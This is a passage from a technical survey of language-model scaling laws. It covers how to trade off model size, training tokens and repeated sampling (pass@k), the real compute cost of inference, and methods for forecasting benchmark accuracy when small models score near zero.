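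Removing high-loss runs from the fit also affected forecasting and choosing differently. It made the power law's forecasts worse, raising the average error on all 24 larger models from 1.96% to 2.34%, but improved its choices under both methods. The errors in the table cover only the 23 larger models with a loss of at most 3.15. With the high-loss runs included, the law predicted that N* would grow 4.7-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 3-fold in the reference, so it favoured models that were too large.

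These differences are large enough to matter. By the corrected Chinchilla law, at 10²¹ FLOP, a regret of 0.039 is like wasting about 35% of the compute, and a regret of 0.007 is like wasting about 7%. Even the reference fit, which used models of all sizes, had a regret of 0.035 when matching N*, so bad extrapolation doesn't explain all of the regret. Another cause is probably that some bins lack a good run of the right size. Choosing by predicted loss has a different weakness as a test. Runs in the same bin can differ in compute, so a law can do well partly because it selects runs that used more.

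The study also compared 181 of the low-loss runs with the theoretical penalty. Their excess loss closely followed the predicted curve, including its roughly quadratic shape near the optimum. The constants came from the same set of runs, so the match supports the form of the penalty more than its ability to predict new runs.

The best split seems less sensitive to the choice of formula than the forecasts are. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that a neural network fitted the 245 runs better than the Chinchilla formula did, but the best splits calculated from the two agreed fairly well. Under the formula, N* grows as C^0.51.

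### Sampling is free in these formulas

The median open model with 1 to 10 billion parameters was trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter, which makes it about seven times smaller than the 20-token rule prescribes for its training compute. If both exponents are 0.3, the penalty implies that a model following the rule could have performed as well with a third of that compute.

But the derivation compares models at the same k and ignores the compute used to generate the attempts, so overtraining always looks wasteful. When Roberts and colleagues include the compute for repeated sampling, the best model is substantially smaller and trained on far more tokens per parameter.

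## Choosing model size, training length and number of attempts together

A small overtrained model needs more training compute than a compute-optimal one to reach the same loss, but less compute per answer. The first scaling law for this tradeoff dealt with models that answer each question once.

### Paying for single answers

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the Chinchilla problem around. Instead of fixing compute and minimising loss, they fix the loss and minimise the compute that a model will use over its whole lifetime:

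6ND + 2N × D_inf.

D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process for its users, which the developer has to estimate before training. There is no closed formula for the answer, so Sardana and colleagues find it numerically. The condition it satisfies is simple, though. Adding 1% more parameters raises both costs by 1%, whereas adding 1% more training tokens raises only the training cost. At the best split, a FLOP spent either way lowers the loss equally, so

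βA/N^β = (1 + D_inf/(3D)) × γB/D^γ.

If nobody uses the model (D_inf = 0), this is the Chinchilla condition. If D_inf = 3D, serving the model takes as much compute as training it. The model should then be small enough that 1% more parameters would lower the loss twice as much as 1% more training tokens.

For example, suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer, until it reaches the same loss, saves 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17% of the total. The smaller model saves 12 billion FLOP per token served, or 2.4 × 10²² over 2 trillion tokens, so its extra training must have taken about 0.7 × 10²² FLOP. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives the break-even point as the extra training compute divided by the saving per token served, which is roughly 600 billion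 tokens here. If the developer serves fewer tokens than that, overtraining uses more compute than it saves.

The effect is modest unless demand is large. To match the quality of a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model with a demand of 100 billion tokens, the best choice is a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 1.18 times as much data. To match a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model with a demand of 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which saves 28%.

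FLOP counts understate the money saved. A model that writes one token at a time may use only about 1% of a chip's arithmetic capacity, compared with 40–60% in training. Sardana and colleagues calculate that, for 2 trillion tokens of demand, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model uses only 1.3% more FLOP than the best alternative but costs 36% more.

All this assumes that small models keep learning when they are trained for unusually long. Sardana and colleagues tested this by training 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss never levelled off, although only the smallest model went past 1,000 tokens per parameter. But the laws they fitted to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter were too optimistic about longer runs. Using the paper's constants, that fit predicts that training a billion-parameter model on 1,000 tokens per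 parameter instead of 100 lowers its loss by about 0.25, while a fit to all the runs predicts only about 0.14. A developer who chooses model size and training length from experiments at ordinary ratios will therefore tend to overtrain too much.

### Two budgets

In this framework, a second attempt at the same question only adds compute. Roberts and colleagues also account for the higher chance of getting a correct answer, by choosing N, D and k to maximise pass@k subject to 6ND ≤ C and 2Nk ≤ C_inf.

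The two budgets are separate: C is a one-off total for training, while C_inf is the compute for one token position across all k answers to a problem. A developer can use this method without predicting how many questions users will ask, but can't use it to decide how to divide money between training and answering, because compute can't move from one budget to the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that this division depends on the number of queries, since a better model improves every later answer while extra sampling improves only the current one.

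### A law with a term for attempts

The first of Roberts and colleagues' two laws, Approach 1, adds a term to the Chinchilla form:

−log pass@k = E + A/N^β + B/D^γ + G/k^δ.

The law is fitted to the average of −log pass@k over problems, not to the negative log of the average pass@k. It has seven constants. When k = 1, its last term is constant, so the law reduces to the ordinary Chinchilla form.

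With both budgets fully used, D = C/(6N) and k = C_inf/(2N), so everything depends on N:

E + A/N^β + B(6N/C)^γ + G(2N/C_inf)^δ.

A larger model lowers the parameter term but raises both of the others, because it gets fewer training tokens and fewer attempts. Setting the derivative with respect to log N to zero gives

βA/N^β = γB/D^γ + δG/k^δ.

Without the last term, this is the Chinchilla condition. The first two terms balance at the Chinchilla split, so the last term, which accounts for the attempts lost to a larger model, makes the best model smaller for any positive G and δ. The direction of the shift can be established without training a model, because it follows from two assumptions: that each attempt uses compute in proportion to N and that more attempts help.

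How far to go is an empirical question. Suppose that β = γ = 0.35, that δ = 0.3, and that 20 tokens per parameter would be best if sampling were free. The answer then depends on how large the attempts term, G/k^δ, is compared with the parameter term, A/N^β, for the model with 20 tokens per parameter:

| Attempts term ÷ parameter term | Best model size, relative to compute-optimal | Best tokens per parameter |
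|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.76 | 35 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 125 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 20,000 |

The recommendation can be anything from mild to extreme overtraining, depending on constants that someone has to measure for the task at hand.

The condition also implies that a larger inference budget favours a larger model, because G/k^δ shrinks as k grows. Under this law, the case for overtraining is therefore strongest when the inference budget is small, although Roberts and colleagues motivate their work with reasoning models that generate hundreds or thousands of samples.

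A larger training budget has the opposite effect. If C grows while C_inf stays fixed, the token term eventually vanishes, and the best N approaches

[βA/(δG) × (C_inf/2)^δ]^(1/(β+δ)),

which doesn't depend on C at all. From then on, all additional training compute goes into tokens. With the exponents above, the inference budget would have to grow roughly in proportion to training compute to keep the best ratio of tokens to parameters constant.

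The same law also works when training and sampling share a single compute budget. If answering every lifetime query once takes T tokens in total, the total compute is 6ND + 2NkT. The condition for model size stays the same, and a second condition requires the ratio of training compute to sampling compute to be γB/D^γ to δG/k^δ. In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (2026), a listener asked Roberts why the method doesn't equalise marginal benefits per unit of compute in this way. Roberts said that the team hadn't explored it, and thought it would still need a parametric law.

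### Whether every model gains equally from more attempts

In the additive law, going from one attempt to k lowers −log pass@k by the same amount for every model. This is correct when success is rare, because the drop is then log k for every model.

The optimisation becomes very simple in this case. If p is the average success probability, pass@k is about kp. Since k = C_inf/(2N),

pass@k ≈ C_inf × p/(2N),

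and the best model is the one with the highest success probability per parameter. Halving the model doubles both the training tokens and the attempts. It is worth doing as long as p falls by less than half. The inference budget multiplies every candidate's score equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. This may be why Roberts and colleagues found that their recommendations changed little between inference budgets, since success was rare on several of their tasks.

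The additive form is harder to defend once success is common. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted exponents that changed with k, and Krajewski and colleagues needed an interaction between training compute and attempts. The additive law also gives each model its own ceiling, because E + A/N^β + B/D^γ stays the same however large k becomes. A real model with a small but positive p on every problem has no such ceiling.

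It isn't clear whether this biases the recommendation towards larger or smaller models. With better models, −log pass@k falls by a larger percentage for each doubling of k, which would favour larger models than the additive law does. But −log pass@k is also already lower for better models, so there is less left to reduce, which would favour smaller ones.

### A law for the spread of difficulty

Approach 2 avoids these problems by modelling how p varies across problems. It first fits a Chinchilla law to the average loss on the correct answers, giving an estimate L̂(N, D). Then it assumes that p follows a Beta distribution with mean μ and concentration ν, where

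μ = θ₂ / (1 + exp(θ₁(L̂ − θ₀))),

ν = exp(θ₃ + θ₄L̂).

The mean μ rises along an S-shaped curve as the loss falls. The concentration ν describes how similar the problems are in difficulty, and when it is high, p is nearly the same for all of them. The usual Beta parameters are a = μν and b = (1 − μ)ν, and pass@k follows from the formula given earlier. The law has ten constants, and k again equals C_inf/(2N). At large k, the miss rate falls roughly as k^(−a). Because a depends on N and D, the exponent on attempts now differs between models. Pass@k also approaches 100% for every model as k grows.

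Approach 2 also has a restriction. N and D affect its result only through L̂, so it predicts the same pass@k at every k for two models with equal loss. In the talk that Snorkel AI published, a listener objected that a more heavily trained or instruction-tuned model may give less varied answers, making it better at small k but possibly worse at large k. Roberts replied that the laws do represent differences in the models' starting levels, and that the team had fine-tuned every checkpoint in the same way. This only partly answers the objection, because neither law has a variable for how varied a model's answers are.

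### The experiments

Roberts and colleagues fitted both laws to 106 checkpoints with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens of web text. Of these, 85 came from an existing suite, and the other 21 are the overtrained models that the team added. All were trained with the same learning rate and batch size, which may suit some model sizes better than others.

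The eight tasks had to be easy enough for such small models. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, while ARC-Easy, SciQ and OpenBookQA consist of science questions. The other four are synthetic sets of 1,000 short completions each, covering factual recall, arithmetic, commonsense and spatial reasoning. In a typical arithmetic item, the model has to give the next number in the pattern 10, 20, 30.

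To test extrapolation, the team fitted the laws to only the 85 older checkpoints and used them to predict the 21 new ones. The average relative error was 2.8% for Approach 1, which predicts −log pass@k, and 8.4% for Approach 2, which predicts pass@k. If each error is relative to the quantity predicted, the two approaches may be about equally good, because an error of 2.8% in −log pass@k changes the implied pass@k by about 9% when −log pass@k is 3.

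The more direct test compared trained models with each other, at C = 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and C_inf = 2 × 10⁹. This inference budget pays for exactly one attempt by a billion-parameter model. The two constraints give the following tokens and attempts for some of the models:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 million | 115 billion | 3,100 | 27 |
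| 84 million | 51 billion | 600 | 12 |
| 149 million | 29 billion | 190 | 6.7 |
| 455 million | 9.4 billion | 21 | 2.2 |
| 611 million | 7.0 billion | 11 | 1.6 |
| 901 million | 4.7 billion | 5 | 1.1 |

On every task, the best overtrained model beat the model that the study calls Chinchilla-optimal:

| Task | Best overtrained model | Chinchilla-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
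| OpenBookQA | 1.4% (37 million) | 0.3% (901 million) |
| SciQ | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| ARC-Easy | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |
| Factual recall | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Arithmetic | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Commonsense | 8.1% (37 million) | 1.4% (901 million) |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37 million) | 1.1% (901 million) |

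On OpenBookQA, for example, the 901-million-parameter model succeeds on about 0.27% of attempts and the 37-million-parameter model on about 0.05%. The larger model is about five times as likely to succeed on each attempt, but the smaller one gets 24 times as many attempts.

The size of the overtrained model's advantage depends on which model it is compared with. On five of the eight tasks, the Chinchilla-optimal model is the largest in the suite, with barely more than one attempt and only about 5 training tokens per parameter. This is far below the rule of 20, and a somewhat smaller model might have been a stronger baseline. LAMBADA gives the fairest comparison, because its Chinchilla-optimal model has 455 million parameters and 21 tokens per parameter. The overtrained model still scored nearly twice as high on that task.

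The best ratio may also be more extreme than any the experiment could test. No run used more than about 120 billion tokens, so 37 million parameters must have been close to the smallest size possible at this training budget. That size did best on six of the eight tasks, so an even smaller model might have done better.

These results are compatible with the earlier finding that overtraining wastes training compute when sampling is free. The 37-million-parameter model is about 12 times smaller than the one that follows the rule of 20. If both exponents are 0.3, the misallocation penalty implies that a run with the optimal split between model size and training length could match the smaller model at equal k with about 18% of the training compute. The developer uses the other 82% to get a model small enough to make 12 times as many attempts at every problem with the same inference compute. Whether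 this is worthwhile depends on how heavily users will sample.

With a fixed inference budget, following the Chinchilla rule can make results worse as the training budget grows, because the rule calls for larger models and each larger model gets fewer attempts. Roberts and colleagues found such declines under the Chinchilla rule, whereas pass@k improved steadily under their own scaling laws.

They then fine-tuned every checkpoint, meaning that they trained it further on example questions and answers from three of the tasks. One version learned to predict both the question and the answer, and the other only the answer. In each cell of this table, the best overtrained model comes first:

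| Task | Trained on question and answer | Trained on answer only |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 2.8% (37 million) v 0.45% (901 million) | 2.6% (37 million) v 0.38% (901 million) |
| SciQ | 56.1% (149 million) v 29.0% (901 million) | 66.8% (84 million) v 57.6% (347 million) |
| ARC-Easy | 5.6% (149 million) v 1.5% (901 million) | 8.2% (37 million) v 3.4% (455 million) |

The overtrained models still did better, but the recommended ratios were somewhat less extreme than for base models. Roberts and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. The gap was smallest on SciQ, where the Chinchilla-optimal model had 347 million parameters and used about 35 training tokens per parameter and nearly three attempts. Neither law includes the compute for this further training, and the experiments didn't cover reinforcement learning.

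### Success without sampling

Roberts and colleagues calculate all of these percentages from the pass@k formula, using the probability that a model assigns to the listed answer as p. They don't generate answers and check them, so the number of attempts can be fractional, such as 1.1.

The method takes little compute, has no sampling noise, and can measure a success probability of one in a million. But it counts an answer as correct only if it matches the listed one word for word, so a model that spreads its probability over several good wordings would look worse than it is. Exact matching suits LAMBADA, where the answer is the last word of a passage. But a science question usually has several acceptable wordings, and the prompts listed for fine-tuning don't show the multiple-choice options, which probably explains why scores on ARC-Easy start below 0.2%.

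In the Snorkel AI transcript, Roberts describes this as a stylised setting with a single correct answer, chosen because p is difficult to estimate for hard problems with many valid solutions. People most want to use repeated sampling on those problems. The study therefore supports its conclusion for short completions by small models, but gives much weaker support for applying the fitted constants to programs or long mathematical arguments.

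The calculation also assumes that checking answers takes no compute and is never wrong. Zhao and Ren more realistically count the compute for both generating and checking each attempt. If checking takes the same compute whichever model wrote the answer, small models lose much of their advantage. For example, if checking an answer takes as much compute as generating it with the 455-million-parameter model, the 37-million-parameter model could make less than twice as many attempts as the larger one with the same total compute, instead of 12 times as many.

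### What an attempt really costs

Even for generation alone, 2N operations per token is only an approximation, because it leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each new token to all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the system caches some intermediate results for every earlier token and reads the whole cache for each new token. The total amount of data read therefore grows with the square of the answer's length.

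*Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes both attention and memory access in the resources needed to generate an answer. It estimates that for answers longer than about 4,000 tokens, attention takes 10 to 1,000 times as many resources as the calculations with the model's parameters. Small models have little advantage in attention because their caches are not proportionally smaller. For 32,000 tokens, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model needs a 3.5 GB cache, while the 32-billion-parameter model, with 53 times the parameters, needs 8 GB.

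Sadhukhan and colleagues used this measure of inference compute to study pass@k on AIME problems from 2024. When they counted only FLOP, repeated sampling from small models reached high accuracy with the least compute. When they also counted memory access, the 14-billion-parameter model with fewer attempts was more efficient. For Qwen3 models smaller than that, using additional inference compute for a larger model was more effective than using it for more attempts. In a second family, based on DeepSeek-R1, the threshold was 7 billion parameters.

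This changes the size of the shift towards overtraining, though not its direction. If an attempt costs compute in proportion to N^ω instead of N, the condition for the best model becomes

βA/N^β = γB/D^γ + ωδG/k^δ.

In the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters makes the cache only 1.18 times as large. If inference consisted only of reading the cache, ω would be about 0.24, and the last term would shrink to a quarter of its size. The best ratio in the third row of the earlier table would then fall from 1,800 tokens per parameter to about 170, assuming the compute-optimal model gets the same number of attempts as before.

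For short answers on a lightly used machine, the error goes the other way. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) point out that a chip answering a single user spends most of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. Attempts generated in parallel can share each fetch, so eight attempts take much less than eight times as long as one. By their simple estimate, an A100 GPU could handle about 150 sequences at once before arithmetic became the bottleneck.

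They compared a 7-billion-parameter coding model making eight attempts with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family making one. By the 2Nk formula, the smaller model uses 1.75 times as much compute. In practice it was faster on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | 7 billion, 8 attempts | 32 billion, 1 attempt | Speed advantage of the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% | 2.0 times |
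| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% | 2.2 times |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% | 5.9 times |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% | 1.3 times |

These are accuracies after selection. The system picked one program using tests it could see, and held-out tests then determined whether that program was correct, so the gains don't depend on a perfect verifier. However, a 3-billion-parameter model with eight attempts fell short of the large model on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench.

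The two studies reach different conclusions mostly because they consider different situations. Sadhukhan and colleagues assume long chains of reasoning and a server that handles many requests at once. Galanti and colleagues test small workloads in which the models write mostly short programs, and they note that serving several users at once uses up the spare capacity. Both studies compare trained models and leave out training compute. Still, a developer who wants to use Roberts and colleagues' laws should first replace k = C_inf/(2N) with the number of attempts the intended hardware can deliver.

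### Extending the laws to 10²⁵ FLOP

Roberts and colleagues also extrapolate both laws to a training budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 390,000 times that of their largest runs. They set the inference budget at 140 billion FLOP per token, the compute the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla uses for a single attempt. Under both laws, the optimal model is far smaller and trained on far more tokens than under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Approach 2 gives an even smaller model and more tokens than Approach 1.

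The inference budget alone accounts for part of this result. Under the rule of 20, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would have about 290 billion parameters, which is too large to make even one attempt within the inference budget. The largest model that could make one attempt has 70 billion parameters. Training it with the full 10²⁵ FLOP takes 24 trillion tokens, or 340 per parameter. The ratio must therefore be at least 17 times the rule of thumb, even without any benefit from repeated sampling.

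The required amount of data soon becomes hard to supply. A model with 7 billion parameters would need about 240 trillion tokens to use the same training budget, 16 times as many as Llama 3 8B was trained on. The laws treat every additional token as equally useful, but a developer who runs out of good text has to repeat it or add worse text. Sardana and colleagues also found that laws fitted at moderate ratios of tokens to parameters overestimated the value of extra tokens at high ratios.

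Some companies already train at such ratios. In the Snorkel AI talk, Roberts mentions Liquid AI's LFM2.5-350M, which has 350 million parameters and was trained on 28 trillion tokens, or 80,000 per parameter. It lies close to the trend that the laws predict. At least one developer therefore seems to consider extreme overtraining worthwhile, but this doesn't test the forecast, because nobody has published the results of a larger model trained with the same compute.

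A later joint law gives a result closer to Chinchilla's. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divides one compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and finds that the best number of pretraining tokens doesn't deviate significantly from the Chinchilla allocation. The budget covers only training, so it leaves out the compute that a smaller model saves on each attempt.

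## Forecasting when small models solve almost nothing

The laws described so far rely on a series of smaller models whose scores improve with compute. On a hard benchmark, these models may solve nothing, and almost any curve fits a row of zeros. Researchers have tried to solve this by sampling far more answers, by predicting accuracy from a quantity that never reaches zero, and by giving the models partial help.

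### Why weak models score zero

A model can improve for a long time before its score moves, because it has to get a whole sequence of tokens right to answer correctly. Suppose that every answer has 50 tokens, that only one wording counts as correct, and that a model gives each correct token the same probability. On a benchmark of 128 such problems, we would expect these results:

| Probability of each correct token | Probability of a whole correct answer | Expected successes, 1 attempt per problem | Expected successes, 100 attempts per problem |
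|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.52% | 0.7 | 66 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 10 | 985 |
| 0.98 | 36% | 47 | 4,660 |

With one attempt per problem, the weakest model will almost certainly score zero, and the model with a probability of 0.90 per token will score zero about half the time. With 100 attempts per problem, only the weakest model is still likely to score zero.

With n answers to a problem, a success probability well below 1/n usually can't be distinguished from zero. The benchmark average can reveal smaller success rates because it pools answers across problems. For example, 100 answers to each of 128 problems can reveal an average success rate of about 1 in 12,800.

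A law for −log pass@k can't use models that score zero, and leaving them out makes weak models look better than they are and progress look slower. The model with a probability of 0.90 per token has a true success rate of 0.5%. If it gets one attempt at each of the 128 problems, it stays in the fit only if it solves at least one, so its measured score in the fit is at least 0.8%.

Sometimes the scores are above zero but still show no trend. Delphi, a series of open base models released in 2026, ranges from 447 million to 25 billion parameters and from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP of training compute. On GSM8K, all the models below 10²² FLOP score between 0.5% and 2%, while the largest scores 25.9%. Van Adrichem and colleagues drew about 49,000 answers for each compute budget below the largest, so too few samples can't explain why the scores stay low across so many budgets. Weak models probably guess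 a few correct numbers, and drawing more answers doesn't remove lucky guesses.

### How often scores follow a trend

Forecasts of benchmark accuracy can also fail for reasons other than low scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from the 2024 study *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. On 18 of them (39%), accuracy improved smoothly as pretraining loss fell and closely followed a simple formula. On the other 28, accuracy got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

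The 39% figure is the share of the 46 tasks that fit a particular formula, not a measure of how far forecasts missed. It also doesn't estimate how often laws for pass@k work, because, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, none of the tasks scored answers that a model had generated. Lourie, Hu and Cho count an S-shaped curve as irregular, although a forecaster who already has models on its rising part may be able to extend it.

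Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers run the experiments. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, accuracy rose and fell in one set of models but improved steadily in another, where the questions had a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend among models with similar losses, but a trend appeared across a wider range of losses. On the question-answering benchmark CoQA, models trained on one dataset seemed to score higher at the same loss than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web text. Lourie and colleagues conclude that forecasters have to check for a trend on their own task and setup.

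### Sampling until an attempt succeeds

The most direct remedy is to keep sampling. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled answers to each problem until r of them were correct, with r as low as 1 or 2, and estimated the success probability as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. A problem with success probability p takes r/p attempts on average, so most of the sampling goes to the hard problems. To limit this, they stopped after about 100,000 attempts if the model still hadn't succeeded.

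The estimate r/K is the value of p that makes the observed result most likely, but it is too high on average when r is small. With p = 0.001 and r = 1, early lucky successes raise the average estimate to about 0.007, seven times the true value. With r = 2 the average is about twice the true value, and with r = 10 it is about 11% too high. When r = 1, the estimate is too high by a larger factor for weaker models, which would make progress look slower than it is.

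Hu and colleagues then fitted

−log pass@1 = A / N^β,

where N is the number of parameters. Their argument for this form starts from the chance of writing a whole answer, which is the product of the chances of its tokens. The negative log of that chance is the sum of the losses on the tokens. If the loss on each token falls towards zero as the same power of N, so does the sum. This assumes that one wording of the answer is much more likely than all the other correct ones.

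They trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and general text. They used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of the model with 2.4 billion. They made one forecast from the benchmark average and another by fitting a curve to each problem and averaging the results. Date Understanding and Emoji Movie, which asks for a film title from a string of emoji, are tasks from the BIG-bench collection.

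| Task and training data | Measured | Forecast from the average | Forecast problem by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05% comes from the best of its four problem-by-problem forecasts, which was for HumanEval with the models trained on code. The other three were off by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19% of the measured rate. These are good forecasts of very low success rates, but they extrapolated only a short way. All the models had about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the target took only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit.

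On the hardest problems, the small models had too few successes to fit a curve, even with repeated sampling. Hu and colleagues instead predicted the loss on the correct answer and converted it into a success rate, using the relationship between the two that they had measured on easier problems.

Hu and colleagues also tried eight tasks, with 20 questions each, that test whether models can pick up unusual patterns from examples. On five tasks, success rates rose faster than the power law allows, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models had no successes even after 100,000 attempts per question. Hu and colleagues rule out one popular explanation for the acceleration, that the tasks take several reasoning steps. If each step follows a power law, the step that improves most slowly eventually limits the success rate, and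 progress slows. They suggest instead that a model may have several internal ways of solving a task, with a faster-improving one taking over as the model grows. They tested this idea only by showing that it fits the curves. The method is also unsuitable for multiple-choice questions, where guessing hides the small improvements it is meant to detect.

Forecasting pass@k at a large k is another way to get nonzero scores from weak models. It doesn't reduce the sampling needed, and a scaling law for pass@10,000 doesn't give pass@1. When success is rare, pass@k is about k times pass@1, so using a large k adds no information. Fitting a Beta distribution to the results can reduce the number of answers needed to estimate pass@k at large k, but only if some of those answers are correct.

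The compute needed for sampling soon becomes the limit. Schaeffer and colleagues drew about 900 million answers for their Pythia experiments on GSM8K and MATH. Brown and colleagues found that none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

### Predicting accuracy from loss

The two-step method, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, might help here because loss keeps falling even while accuracy stays at zero. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a version by Bhagia and colleagues that uses the loss on the task itself. Krajewski and colleagues found the two-step method less accurate than a direct power law, but they fitted both to models that already scored above the floor.

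The second step fails here because the conversion from loss to accuracy can't be fitted without models that solve some of the problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues showed this with ten Delphi models. They measured loss in bits per byte on GSM8K's worked solutions, which reflects how well a model predicts each byte of the text. They fitted a power law from compute to bits per byte and an S-shaped curve from bits per byte to accuracy. When they used only the smaller models, the forecasts stayed close to zero and missed the largest model's accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points.

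Will Held, who published the Delphi models, had dealt with this by fitting the second step to eleven models from outside the series. Some were stronger than the largest Delphi model, so their results showed the shape of the whole curve. When van Adrichem and colleagues tried this, the second step fitted well, but errors in the first step still made many of the forecasts inaccurate because the target was on a steep part of the curve, where a small change in bits per byte changes accuracy a lot. For example, an error of 0.5 in the log-odds of success would change a forecast of 26% to 17% or 37%, but a forecast of 2% only to 1.2% or 3.3%.

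Developers training the strongest model so far have no stronger models to take the curve from. Even when stronger models exist, their curve may not apply to the new model. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie et al.) links equal loss to equal capability on the assumption that the models share the same pretraining data, but other developers' models are usually trained on different data.

### Proxy metrics

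Patel and colleagues look for a better predictor than loss. They run a model over an expert's worked solution and examine its predictions for each token, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's five most likely choices and how uncertain the model is. Ten such measurements, combined with eight ways of weighting the tokens, give 80 proxy metrics. Each solution needs only one forward pass because the model doesn't generate an answer. A model that can't solve a problem may still give a high probability to the right next step when it can read all the earlier ones.

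These metrics are good at ranking models. Patel and colleagues trained a combination of all 80 metrics on some benchmarks and used it to rank 18 reasoning models on other benchmarks. The rank correlation with the models' actual scores was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for a single metric chosen in the same way and 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text.

Proxy metrics also help with choosing what to train. On the 25 datasets from *DataDecide*, comparing small models on a single proxy metric identified the better of two datasets over 85% of the time, with about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. Reaching the same accuracy with the small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute.

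The evidence on forecasting is more limited. Patel and colleagues used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of training a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million steps. Over ten multiple-choice benchmarks, forecasts from proxy metrics were off by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for loss and 5.5 for compute. The proxy metrics gave the best forecast on five of the ten. The test covered only one model, and they leave open whether the same curves hold across model sizes. They also didn't forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tasks, where small models most often score zero.

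### The likelihood of reference solutions

For their Pythia work, Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a law for pass@k that uses reference solutions, the worked answers supplied with GSM8K and MATH. It has the form

−log pass@k = E₀(k) + K₀(k) × [−log(average likelihood)]^κ(k),

where the average likelihood is the probability the model gives to the reference solution, averaged over the benchmark's problems. E₀, K₀ and κ are fitted constants with different values for each k. A likelihood can be extremely small without being zero, and computing it takes no sampling.

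The paper's text describes this predictor as an average of log-likelihoods, but its formula averages the likelihoods themselves. If these are the probabilities of whole solutions, the formula would mostly reflect the shortest and most predictable ones. For example, if one solution has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and another 10⁻⁴⁰, their average is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and making the second a billion times more likely would hardly change it.

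On GSM8K, fits to models with about 100,000 times less compute than the largest Pythia gave nearly the same constants as a fit to all the models, for every k. The compute law's constants settled only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target. On MATH, however, the exponent κ was stable over only about two orders of magnitude, while the compute law's α was stable over three, so the extra stability may be particular to GSM8K.

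It also didn't make the forecasts much better. In backtests, the error was similar to that of the compute law and the parameters-and-tokens law, slightly lower for small k and slightly higher for large k.

These backtests gave the reference-solution law an advantage that a real forecast wouldn't have. To predict the largest model's pass@k, the formula needs the likelihood that model assigns to the reference solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues describe no way of predicting this likelihood from compute, so they evidently measured it on the trained model. Before training, a developer would have to extrapolate it from smaller models. When E₀ is close to zero, a small relative error in the likelihood's negative log becomes about κ times as large in −log pass@k.

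Once a model exists, the law could still give a rough estimate of pass@10,000 from one forward pass per problem, without drawing 10,000 answers. Schaeffer and colleagues say it isn't obvious why this works, since a problem usually has many valid solutions, of which the reference is only one. They also ask whether the relationship would hold if developers optimised heavily for it. For example, a model that memorised the reference solutions would give them a high likelihood without being better at solving new problems.

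Loss on reference solutions poorly predicted the ranking of the nearly tied models that van Adrichem and colleagues compared on AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. Kendall's τ between the ranking by loss and the true ranking was 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam, where the ranking by loss was no better than chance. Nearly tied models are hard to rank by any method, but on AIME, using just two sampled answers per problem worked about as well as using the loss.

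### Making the benchmark easier by degrees

Instead of replacing accuracy with another quantity, van Adrichem and colleagues make the problems easier until small models can solve some of them. They give the model help, which they call a hint, and vary its strength, H. At H = 0 the model faces the original benchmark. They use three kinds of hint:

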